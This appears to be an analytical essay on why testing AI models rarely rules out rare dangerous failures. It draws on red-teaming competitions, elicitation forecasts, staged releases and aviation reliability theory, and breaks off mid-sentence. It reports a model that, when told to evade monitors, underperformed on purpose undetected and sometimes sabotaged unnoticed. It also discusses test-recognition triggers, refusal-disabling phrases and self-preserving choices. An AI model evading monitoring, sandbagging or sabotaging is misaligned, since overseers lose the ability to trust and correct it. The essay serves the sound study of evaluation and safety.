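Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that outside evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks for an assessment and often only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Evaluators also lose time to strict limits on how fast they can query a model, to faults that appear only after hours of testing, and to updates that invalidate their earlier results. Several contributors work for evaluators, who would benefit from better access, but the published cases fit the paper's description. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, and SecureBio had four business days with Astra in 2026.

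Developers have more time and far more computing power. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports about 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming before the models' general release in July. OpenAI measures this in hours on an A100 chip, and a single A100 would take 80 years to do that much work. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks it ran in that time, so we can't compare this testing directly with the number of queries users send.

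Suppose a model does something harmful in response to one query in ten million. If testers send 100,000 queries drawn from the same mix as real use, they have a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. The behaviour will occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles a billion daily queries, and on average the first case will come within a quarter of an hour.

Testers would need 30 million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. These would cost $300,000 at one cent each, which a large developer can afford, but $5 billion at the Zero Energy price of $168 each.

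Even 100 cases a day can go unnoticed, because a person who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report it.

### When a tester's query is worth 100,000 of a user's

Most users aren't searching for harm. Suppose one in 100,000 is, or 12,000 people, and each spends an hour a week on it. A team of 100 testers working 40 hours a week for four weeks puts in 16,000 hours. The people searching for harm would pass that total in their second week. If every user spent just one minute a week using the model, all users together would pass it in about eight minutes, but this ordinary use mainly reveals failures that need no bad intent, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

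Testers also have advantages over users. They know which danger they are looking for, they can employ specialists, and a developer can give them a version of the model that doesn't refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to a version it calls "railfree" and to the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI told it about incidents that had come up internally. A developer's own staff can also fine-tune the model. Brundage and colleagues don't include fine-tuning in their list of the deepest access they knew of in early pilots with outside evaluators.

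Testers can sometimes learn more by removing a model's refusals than by sending it many times more queries. Suppose a model can write a working attack, but because of its refusals it does so only once in ten million requests. If the version without refusals succeeds in 1% of attempts, testers need 300 queries for a 95% chance of discovering the ability. Users of the released model would need 30 million queries for the same chance.

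This advantage applies only to capabilities. Testers can't learn how well the refusals work from a version without them, so they have to attack the finished system as outsiders would, with less time than outsiders have.

If future models show fewer bad tendencies, they may have improved, or they may have learned to evade the developer's monitoring. METR says testers can't tell which from a traditional evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

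### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Developers can bring some of the variety of real users into testing by paying strangers to attack their models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The competition covered 22 models, some of them not yet released, in 44 simulated settings. The organisers later built a benchmark from the attacks and ran it on 19 models, which some accounts mistakenly give as the number in the competition.

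About one attempt in 29 succeeded, and the prize fund of $171,800 came to less than $3 per success. Participants succeeded against every model and on every type of behaviour they were asked to elicit.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so the 62,000 successes represent fewer than 62,000 separate flaws. The violations included leaks of private data and forbidden purchases, which are far from catastrophic, and the models are now old. A skilled team of ten could also have found failures that occur in 3% of attempts, so the competition is poor evidence that crowds find rare dangers that professionals miss. It is better evidence that a crowd can cheaply find many ways past a model's rules.

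### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 queries designed to extract dangerous instructions, and it refuses them all. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each query came to succeeding, which a simple count of failures doesn't show.

A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that the model almost always refuses might still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Researchers can calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, without sending the query a million times.

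Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score that rises with *p*:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare events, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

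ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting the share equal to 1/*n* then gives the score to expect from the most dangerous query in *n*:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in this last line, but that sign doesn't follow from the previous line. Converting the score back into a probability shows that −ln *Q(n)* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

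For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 works once in 10^8 attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10^6. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
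| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 12 |

Testers who saw 1,000 refusals would therefore predict that at least one of a billion users will send a query that works about one time in 12. Small errors in the slope matter more when the prediction extends this far. From the same starting point, the predicted success rate would be 1 in 48 if the exponent fell by 20% at each step, and about 1 in 5 if it fell by 30%.

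Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

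The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were wrong by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most errors overestimated the danger, which is the safer direction. The method underestimated it only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

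These experiments mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 5 percentage points, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

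The forecasts depend on the tail of the distribution keeping its shape beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, but a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same mix, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that switches off the model's refusals completely. A sample of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include that phrase, and the scores of the sampled queries may show no trace of it. The straight line could then fit the sample perfectly and still miss the most dangerous queries.

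Researchers are finding ways to measure the elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. Researchers sample from that version, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model would be to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

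### Replaying the previous model's traffic

OpenAI tests a new model by giving it the earlier parts of users' conversations with older models and measuring how often it misbehaves when it continues them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares predictions made this way with what happened after the release of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, this method gave better estimates of the rate of misbehaviour than deliberately challenging prompts did. It was also better at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

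The predictions can still be wrong because users start asking for different things, or because the simulated tools don't behave like the real ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that the method loses resolution as events get rarer. OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its staff's programming tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A behaviour that occurs once in a million such tasks would have had about a 5% chance of appearing in that simulation.

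### What a gradual release can reveal

Developers can also release a model to a few users first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company gave a small group of trusted partners access to the model on 26 June, at the US government's request. OpenAI released it generally 13 days later, and says it used the preview to stress-test and strengthen its defences.

If the partners sent 200,000 queries a day, they had a 23% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in ten million queries. OpenAI chose partners it trusted, so they were also unlikely to use the model as a criminal would.

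Astra's first stage was also short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the first stage was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities, and compares it to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Giving defenders a head start can prevent harm, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if attackers had the same access.

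Even a long, closely watched release stage justifies only a modest expansion in the next one. By the rule of three, a stage with no failures can't rule out, at 95% confidence, an average of nearly 30 failures in the next stage if it is ten times as large. That may be acceptable for rude answers, which the developer can correct before the following stage, but not for a failure that could start a pandemic.

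Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Brundage and colleagues recommend them because they let a broad pool of researchers scrutinize systems continuously. OpenAI runs bounties for security and biology, and for GPT-5.6 it added a process for fixing reported problems quickly. If nobody claims a bounty, the developer learns little unless it knows how many skilled people tried and whether a criminal buyer would have paid more.

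Monitoring can catch misuse that nobody reports. OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and its system can automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. But rare misuse is hard to pick out. Suppose 100 of a billion daily queries are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about a million queries a day, of which only 90 are harmful. A second monitor could check the flagged queries more thoroughly, but it would have to be extremely accurate to leave few enough for people to read.

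Astra may also be harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI found it less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When pushed to evade monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to without being told.

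Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts during deployment. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic to estimate how much longer it can run the model at low risk. The developer would get a warning before the first failure and could keep correcting the forecast as new queries arrived.

Outsiders see little of what developers learn once their systems are in use. Brundage and colleagues describe outside assessments as one-off snapshots, and say that developers often change their systems without giving evaluators early access to reassess them. Outsiders therefore learn of these findings mainly when developers choose to publish them.

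### When learning from use comes too late

A developer can safely learn from a failure if it notices the failure quickly, can correct the model and can tolerate the damage done in the meantime. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing the rollout, though some users may already have acted on the model's advice.

Someone who has copied dangerous information from a model, such as a working protocol for a pathogen, still has it after the developer corrects the model. The harm may come months later, so unless a monitor flagged the original conversation, the developer may have no sign that anything went wrong. A monitor can prevent this by blocking the answer before the user sees it, but only if it detects the danger.

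If a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of these ways to learn and respond. It can't see what people ask, suspend their accounts or make them install a safer version. It can't recall the model either, because other people have their own copies. The same happens if the weights are stolen.

Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. In the earlier example, that cuts the queries needed to get a working attack from 30 million to 300.

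A developer could offer a model as an online service for six months and publish the weights only if it found no serious misuse. This would provide good evidence about ordinary use. But attackers would have faced refusals, monitoring and account bans, which someone with the published weights can remove or avoid. Fine-tuning the model for harm before publication is a more relevant test, although it can't account for later improvements in training methods.

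## Can testing show that a failure is extremely rare?

In 1969 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. Software in an aircraft or nuclear plant must almost never fail dangerously, but a program with many bugs can meet that standard if real use hardly ever triggers them. Testing can measure how often a program fails unless failures are too rare, and by the early 1990s researchers had worked out where that limit lies.

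Aviation regulators require any failure that would stop an aircraft from landing safely to be so unlikely that it isn't expected to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, translate this into about one failure in a billion hours. That figure is reasonable because even at that rate, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

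### Three billion hours without a failure

The rule of three applies to hours as well as to trials. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure. That takes about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, looked for a way around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and did not find one. They start from the observation that software fails when an input triggers a design flaw that was there from the first day, not because it wears out. Each input has some small probability *p* of triggering a flaw, so the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of inputs.

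A flight-control computer takes about ten inputs a second. For it to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, *p*, its chance of failing on each input, must be about 3 in 10^15. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years on average, and a single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate.

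Engineers normally fix each bug they find, so the failure rate falls as testing goes on. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate this fall. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. Removing six bugs from the first program had cut its chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. According to the model, the program would reach the flight-control target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug caused failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). In the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the trend continues unchanged while the failure rate falls by another 11 orders of magnitude.

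Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so testers have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it as much as before.

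Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system acts only once a month, and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They doubted this would help much, because slow systems usually do more work per input, and testers also have to check whether each output is right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

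### Even odds of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini ask a more direct question. If a system has run for *t₀* hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another *t* hours? Suppose we begin with no idea of its failure rate λ. At any given rate, the probability of the clean run is e^(−λ*t₀*), so we give each possible rate a weight in proportion to that number. The chance of surviving *t* more hours at that rate is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over all the weighted rates gives

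*t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*)

When *t* equals *t₀*, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. For a 95% chance of a further billion hours without failure, we would need to have seen 19 billion already.

There are other ways to represent ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that none would close a gap of several orders of magnitude. In one of their examples, engineers want a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only 1,000 hours. The test can support that conclusion only if the engineers essentially believe it before the test begins.

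Cars are an easier case, because people already accept a fairly high rate of fatal accidents. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

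A large company could manage that with more cars. But Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the public will want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or more than 1,200 years for the same 100 cars. If the company updated the software during the test, it would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

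### What prior confidence buys

Engineers who have studied a system's design don't start from ignorance. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to combine what they know with a feasible amount of testing. They first estimate the probability *q* that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, they assume whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst. Let *y* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the test. The chance of a further clean run *k* times as long as the test is then

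[*q* + (1 − *q*)*y*^(*k*+1)] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*y*]

The conservative answer is the lowest value that this expression takes for any *y* between 0 and 1:

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Chance of an equally long clean run | Chance of one ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 48% | at least 16% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 95% | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |
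| 99% | at least 99.7% | at least 99.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby write that if engineers are already 95% sure a system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. If they start from ignorance, the chance is 9%. Most of the difference comes from the engineers' prior confidence. Being 95% sure already implies at least a 95% chance that the system will never fail dangerously, and the test raises the chance of getting through the next 10*n* hours only to 96.4%.

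A modest test can still be enough to begin service. Suppose a new type of aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in its first year. Testing for 10,000 hours without a failure supports a claim about that year, but only when combined with the prior confidence. The first year's record then supports a claim about the next year, when more aircraft will be flying. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. They accept a critic's point that the first passengers bear more risk than later ones, but argue that the estimated risk is tolerable from the start.

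A developer's past successes can justify only a little of that confidence. If a method has produced a safe system in all *n* projects so far, and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, and it applies only if the next project closely resembles the earlier ones. An AI developer with ten harmless releases could claim no more than 92% from that record alone, and probably less, because each new model is more capable than the last.

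### Why three programs are not much safer than one

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by installing spares. The software equivalent is to have three teams separately write the same program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours. Testers could check each version's failure rate in about five weeks.

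The calculation depends on independence. Butler and Finelli show that without it, the chance that the same system fails within an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson could reject the assumption with 99% confidence, and other researchers later reached the same conclusion in their own experiments.

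Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each programmer's version of a program fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

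Testers can't easily measure this dependence and correct for it. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in a century of testing. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would think the system is more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

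Separate versions improve reliability, but not by a predictable amount. The same is true of adding a classifier to catch harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. If the refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 1%, together they will miss 0.1% only if their misses are unrelated. A request in an obscure code might get past both, and if every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusals, together they will miss 1%. A telecoms engineer quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) insists that separate AI systems should generate code and the guardrails around it. That is sensible, but Knight and Leveson's separate versions showed that separation does not guarantee unrelated failures.

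### What aviation relies on instead

Airliners are very safe, even though nobody tests flight software for a billion hours. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers achieve this. Engineers set out the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, decide what each system has to do, search for hazards and write safety requirements to deal with them. They then specify how the system will work and check the code against the specification, mainly through reviews, analysis and testing. Finally, they have to explain in a written argument why these steps make the system safe.

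According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the code properly. They trace the software-related accidents to earlier stages of development. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the requirements hadn't covered false readings from a single sensor. The software could have passed every test against those requirements without revealing the danger.

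Simple designs make such checking possible. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proof and reliability analysis are practical only when designers plan for them, for instance by limiting how many components interact. Littlewood and Strigini add that designers can keep each new system close to an older, trusted one. If designers replace only a known weak part, much of the evidence about the older system still applies.

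The aviation industry also learns from aircraft in service. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and regulators order repairs or ground the fleet, as the US regulator did with the 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the planes keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

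None of this measured a failure rate of one in a billion hours before the first flight. The best evidence that the process works is the later safety record. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody had a way to validate such low failure rates for complex software. They also warned about relying on records. The Bell telephone network's switches reportedly met their target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

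### From flight computers to language models

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that testing AI is not enough, for the same reasons. Engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the safety properties they claim for it, and nobody knows this about large language models. Bloomfield and Rushby say these models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects", which further training can reduce but not eliminate. In the table above, the prior probability of no dangerous faults is then close to zero, so a test run without failures is weak evidence that a much longer period of use will also be free of them.

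The number of trials may not be the main obstacle. At one cent each, three billion short queries would cost $30 million, and a service that handles a billion queries a day handles that many in three days. In that respect, a chatbot is more like Butler and Finelli's exception than like a flight computer.

But those queries would have to match the model's *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions in real use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this is hard even for a claim of one failure in 1,000. Testers must know the profile and sample from it at random, reproduce the real environment, judge every result correctly, and have reason to think that the future will resemble the past. Engineers have spent decades measuring the physics, weather and flight routes that determine an autopilot's profile, but a general-purpose model's profile depends on what its users decide to do with it.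 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another, so a clean record with office workers wouldn't show how reliable the model would be with hackers.

Unlike an autopilot in turbulence, a model also faces people who search for its weakest point. Suppose an odd phrase makes a model give dangerous answers, and it appears by chance in one query in ten billion. Testers who saw three billion clean queries would be right to say that the failure rate was below one in a billion. Then someone finds the phrase and posts it online, and the next day 10,000 people use it. If the service handles a billion queries a day, the failure rate has risen 100,000-fold, although the model hasn't changed. To protect against attackers, engineers in other fields often design for the worst attack they consider credible instead of estimating an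 average rate.

The model doesn't stay the same for long, either. GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months after Astra. If users spent 20 million hours a week with one model, they would need almost three years to reach three billion hours. An aircraft designer can replace one part without changing the others, but further training can change any of a model's weights, and nobody can yet say which earlier evidence still applies afterward.

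Finally, an autopilot has a specification, such as holding the aircraft's altitude within a certain range, but a general-purpose model does not, so the oracle problem arises again. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the standard for such systems as "I know it when I see it". The harm may also be undefined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for example, had to supply its own definition of "severe harm".

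They advise making safety depend on the model as little as possible. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a short conventional program blocks any payment above $10,000. Keeping payments within that limit then depends on the program, which engineers can check line by line, and on the agent being unable to bypass it. This approach works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. No short program can tell whether a biology answer would help a terrorist, so that check needs another AI model, which has rare defects of its own.

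Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as outsiders to AI and promote an assurance method they developed. Their claim that aligning opaque models is "an intractable problem" comes from a two-page position paper and goes further than the paper's evidence. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on that claim. If testing can't establish a tiny failure rate for a flight computer, even though engineers know its inputs and specification well, it is unlikely to do so for a language model.

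### Many harms need much weaker bounds

Most AI failures are less serious than plane crashes, so holding them all to aviation's standard would be unreasonable. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four levels of assurance, from one failure in 1,000 to one in a trillion. They suggest the strictest level for risks to human existence, though they call these allocations speculative. The table applies the levels to single tasks that cost either one cent, for a short query, or $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy.

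| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Cost at one cent | Cost at $168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $500,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | $500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million | $500 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | $30 billion | $500 trillion |

The first row is more than enough for a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong opening hours. Sometimes the right comparison is with people. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a moderately reliable surgical robot could reduce the current risk, because human surgeons make mistakes too. Many AI safeguards also still fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured directly. For example, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests, and a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate a rate like that.

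Even for a catastrophe, the acceptable failure rate for the model can be much higher than the acceptable rate of harm if other barriers also prevent attacks. Suppose 100 groups a year try to use a model for a biological attack, and 99% of those the model helps still fail because they lack skill, materials or secrecy. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below one in 10,000, the model must help with no more than one attempt in 10,000. Showing that takes 30,000 trials in which the model never helps, rather than billions.

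Each of those trials would have to imitate a determined group that may work for months, so 30,000 is still far too many. The 99% figure also has to hold for groups that have the model's help. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen may also teach laboratory skills, suggest where to buy materials and advise on avoiding detection. The barriers would then fail together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make the attack look much less likely than it is.

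## What do the mathematical impossibility results prove?

Most tests can't include three billion clean trials, but more money or faster computers would make that number more feasible. Some researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that no tester with certain powers could determine whether a model is safe. Most of their proofs describe a safe model and a dangerous one that the tester can't tell apart without being very lucky. The conclusion applies to anyone who can't rule out the dangerous model in advance.

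### Testing in many environments

Wu and colleagues, who define a capability as a summary of scores across a task family, start with a tester who wants to know a model's average failure rate in each of *m* environments, such as hospitals, law firms and schools. If the environments have nothing in common, results from one reveal nothing about the others, and the tester has to start afresh in each. To get every estimate within ε of the truth, the tester needs a number of samples on the order of

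*m*/ε²

In the proof, each environment consists of a single question, and a separate coin toss for each one decides whether the model gets it wrong slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Telling the two cases apart takes about 1/ε² attempts, and this has to be repeated for every question because the results for one give no information about the others. With 1,000 environments and a permitted error of five percentage points, *m*/ε² is 400,000. Finding the failure rate in only the worst environment is no easier, because any of the 1,000 could be the worst.

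Real environments often overlap. Office workers and students ask many of the same questions in different proportions, so one answer can count towards both estimates. The tester draws questions from a single mixture *q*. To estimate the failure rate in environment *i*, the tester multiplies each result by *pᵢ(z)*/*q(z)*, which is how much more common question *z* is in that environment than in the mixture. Large weights make an estimate unreliable, because a few results then dominate it. The *χ²-radius*, written *V*, measures this problem for the best possible mixture:

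*V* = minimum over *q* of the maximum over *i* of the average of (*pᵢ(z)*/*q(z)* − 1)²

The average is over questions drawn from *q*. The number of samples that suffices is then on the order of

(1 + *V*) × ln(*m*/α)/ε²

where α is the permitted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε. Suppose each of the 1,000 environments uses half of a shared pool of questions, all equally often. With an even mixture of the whole pool, every weight is either 2 or 0, so *V* is at most 1. For α = 5%, the expression comes to about 7,900 instead of 400,000, though both figures leave out constants. If the environments share no questions, *V* is 999 and the saving disappears.

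Wu and colleagues also prove that testers can't avoid the dependence on *V*, provided that no environment gives vanishingly rare inputs far more weight than the tester's own sampling does. They leave open whether the bound holds without this condition.

Overlap helps with varied users but not with varied configurations, because each run uses only one configuration. The 244 million configurations in the earlier example therefore don't overlap. Estimating the failure rate in each to within five percentage points would take on the order of 100 billion runs, unless testers had a reason to think that results in one configuration predict results in another.

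Wu and colleagues assume throughout that the tester fully knows the task family, including every environment and how common each input is in it. Nobody has that knowledge for a general-purpose model. The assumption makes their method for overlapping environments look easier than it would be in practice, but it strengthens their negative results, because even a tester with perfect knowledge of the tasks would face the same limits.

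### A few hidden errors

A model has a rule-like ability, such as always adding correctly or never revealing a password, only if it never makes an error, so a high average score cannot establish that ability. Wu and colleagues prove that no feasible number of black-box queries can distinguish a model with such an ability from one with a few hidden errors.

Suppose each input is a string of *n* bits, so there are 2^*n* possible inputs. A tester may try *T* of them and wants to count the inputs on which the model fails, to within *M*. If

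*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^*n*/4

then, whatever method the tester uses, there is some model for which the count will be wrong more than a third of the time.

The proof uses a coin toss to choose between two models. One always answers correctly, and the other fails on a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs that starts at a random place. The tester's queries have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, the tester sees only correct answers from either model, and no single estimate of the number of failures is within *M* of both zero and 2*M* + 1.

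For inputs of 100 bits, or about a dozen characters of text, three bad inputs are enough to make a tester fail even after 10^29 queries. A service that handles a billion queries a day would take more than 10^17 years to process that many.

The flawed model doesn't have to be complicated, because a small network of simple logic gates can check whether an input lies in the block. Wu and colleagues state the theorem for such networks, which are called Boolean circuits. They expect similar results for neural networks but don't prove them. The theorem also assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

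Three bad inputs among 2^100 would almost never come up by chance. Like the odd phrase in the earlier example, they matter only if somebody knows about them.

### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, studies inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. For example, a self-driving car might be tested mostly on clear roads and then sold in a snowy region. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when the input contains a trigger, such as snow.

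In his notation, ε is the trigger's probability in each test, δ is its probability in each real use, and *m* is the number of tests. *L* is the gap in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. However the tester estimates the risk, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*

The factor (1 − ε)^*m* is the probability that no test contains the trigger. In this case, the two models produce the same results, even though their true risks differ by at least δ*L*. A tester who can't tell them apart will, on average, put the estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks half the time, and will then be off by at least δ*L*/2. The average error in this case is therefore at least δ*L*/4.

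For example, let ε = 0.00001, *m* = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and *L* = 1, so that the model either never causes harm or causes it in 10% of uses. The tests then have a 90.5% chance of missing the trigger, and the error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. Even a tester who hedges by reporting a risk between 0% and 10% faces this minimum. If the model is dangerous, a tester who reports zero risk whenever the tests find no harm will be wrong by ten percentage points about 90% of the time.

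With 300,000 tests, the bound falls to about 0.001. So for any fixed ε, the result is about how much testing is needed, like the rule of three. If a model recognises tests, as some now do, and uses that recognition as its trigger, ε could be close to zero, and no practical number of tests would help.

The theorem assumes that the tester draws inputs passively from a fixed mix, has no data from real use, and gets no hint of the trigger from the model's other behaviour. But a tester who thinks of snow can simply test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers *adaptive* testers, who choose each query in the light of earlier answers. For them the bound is

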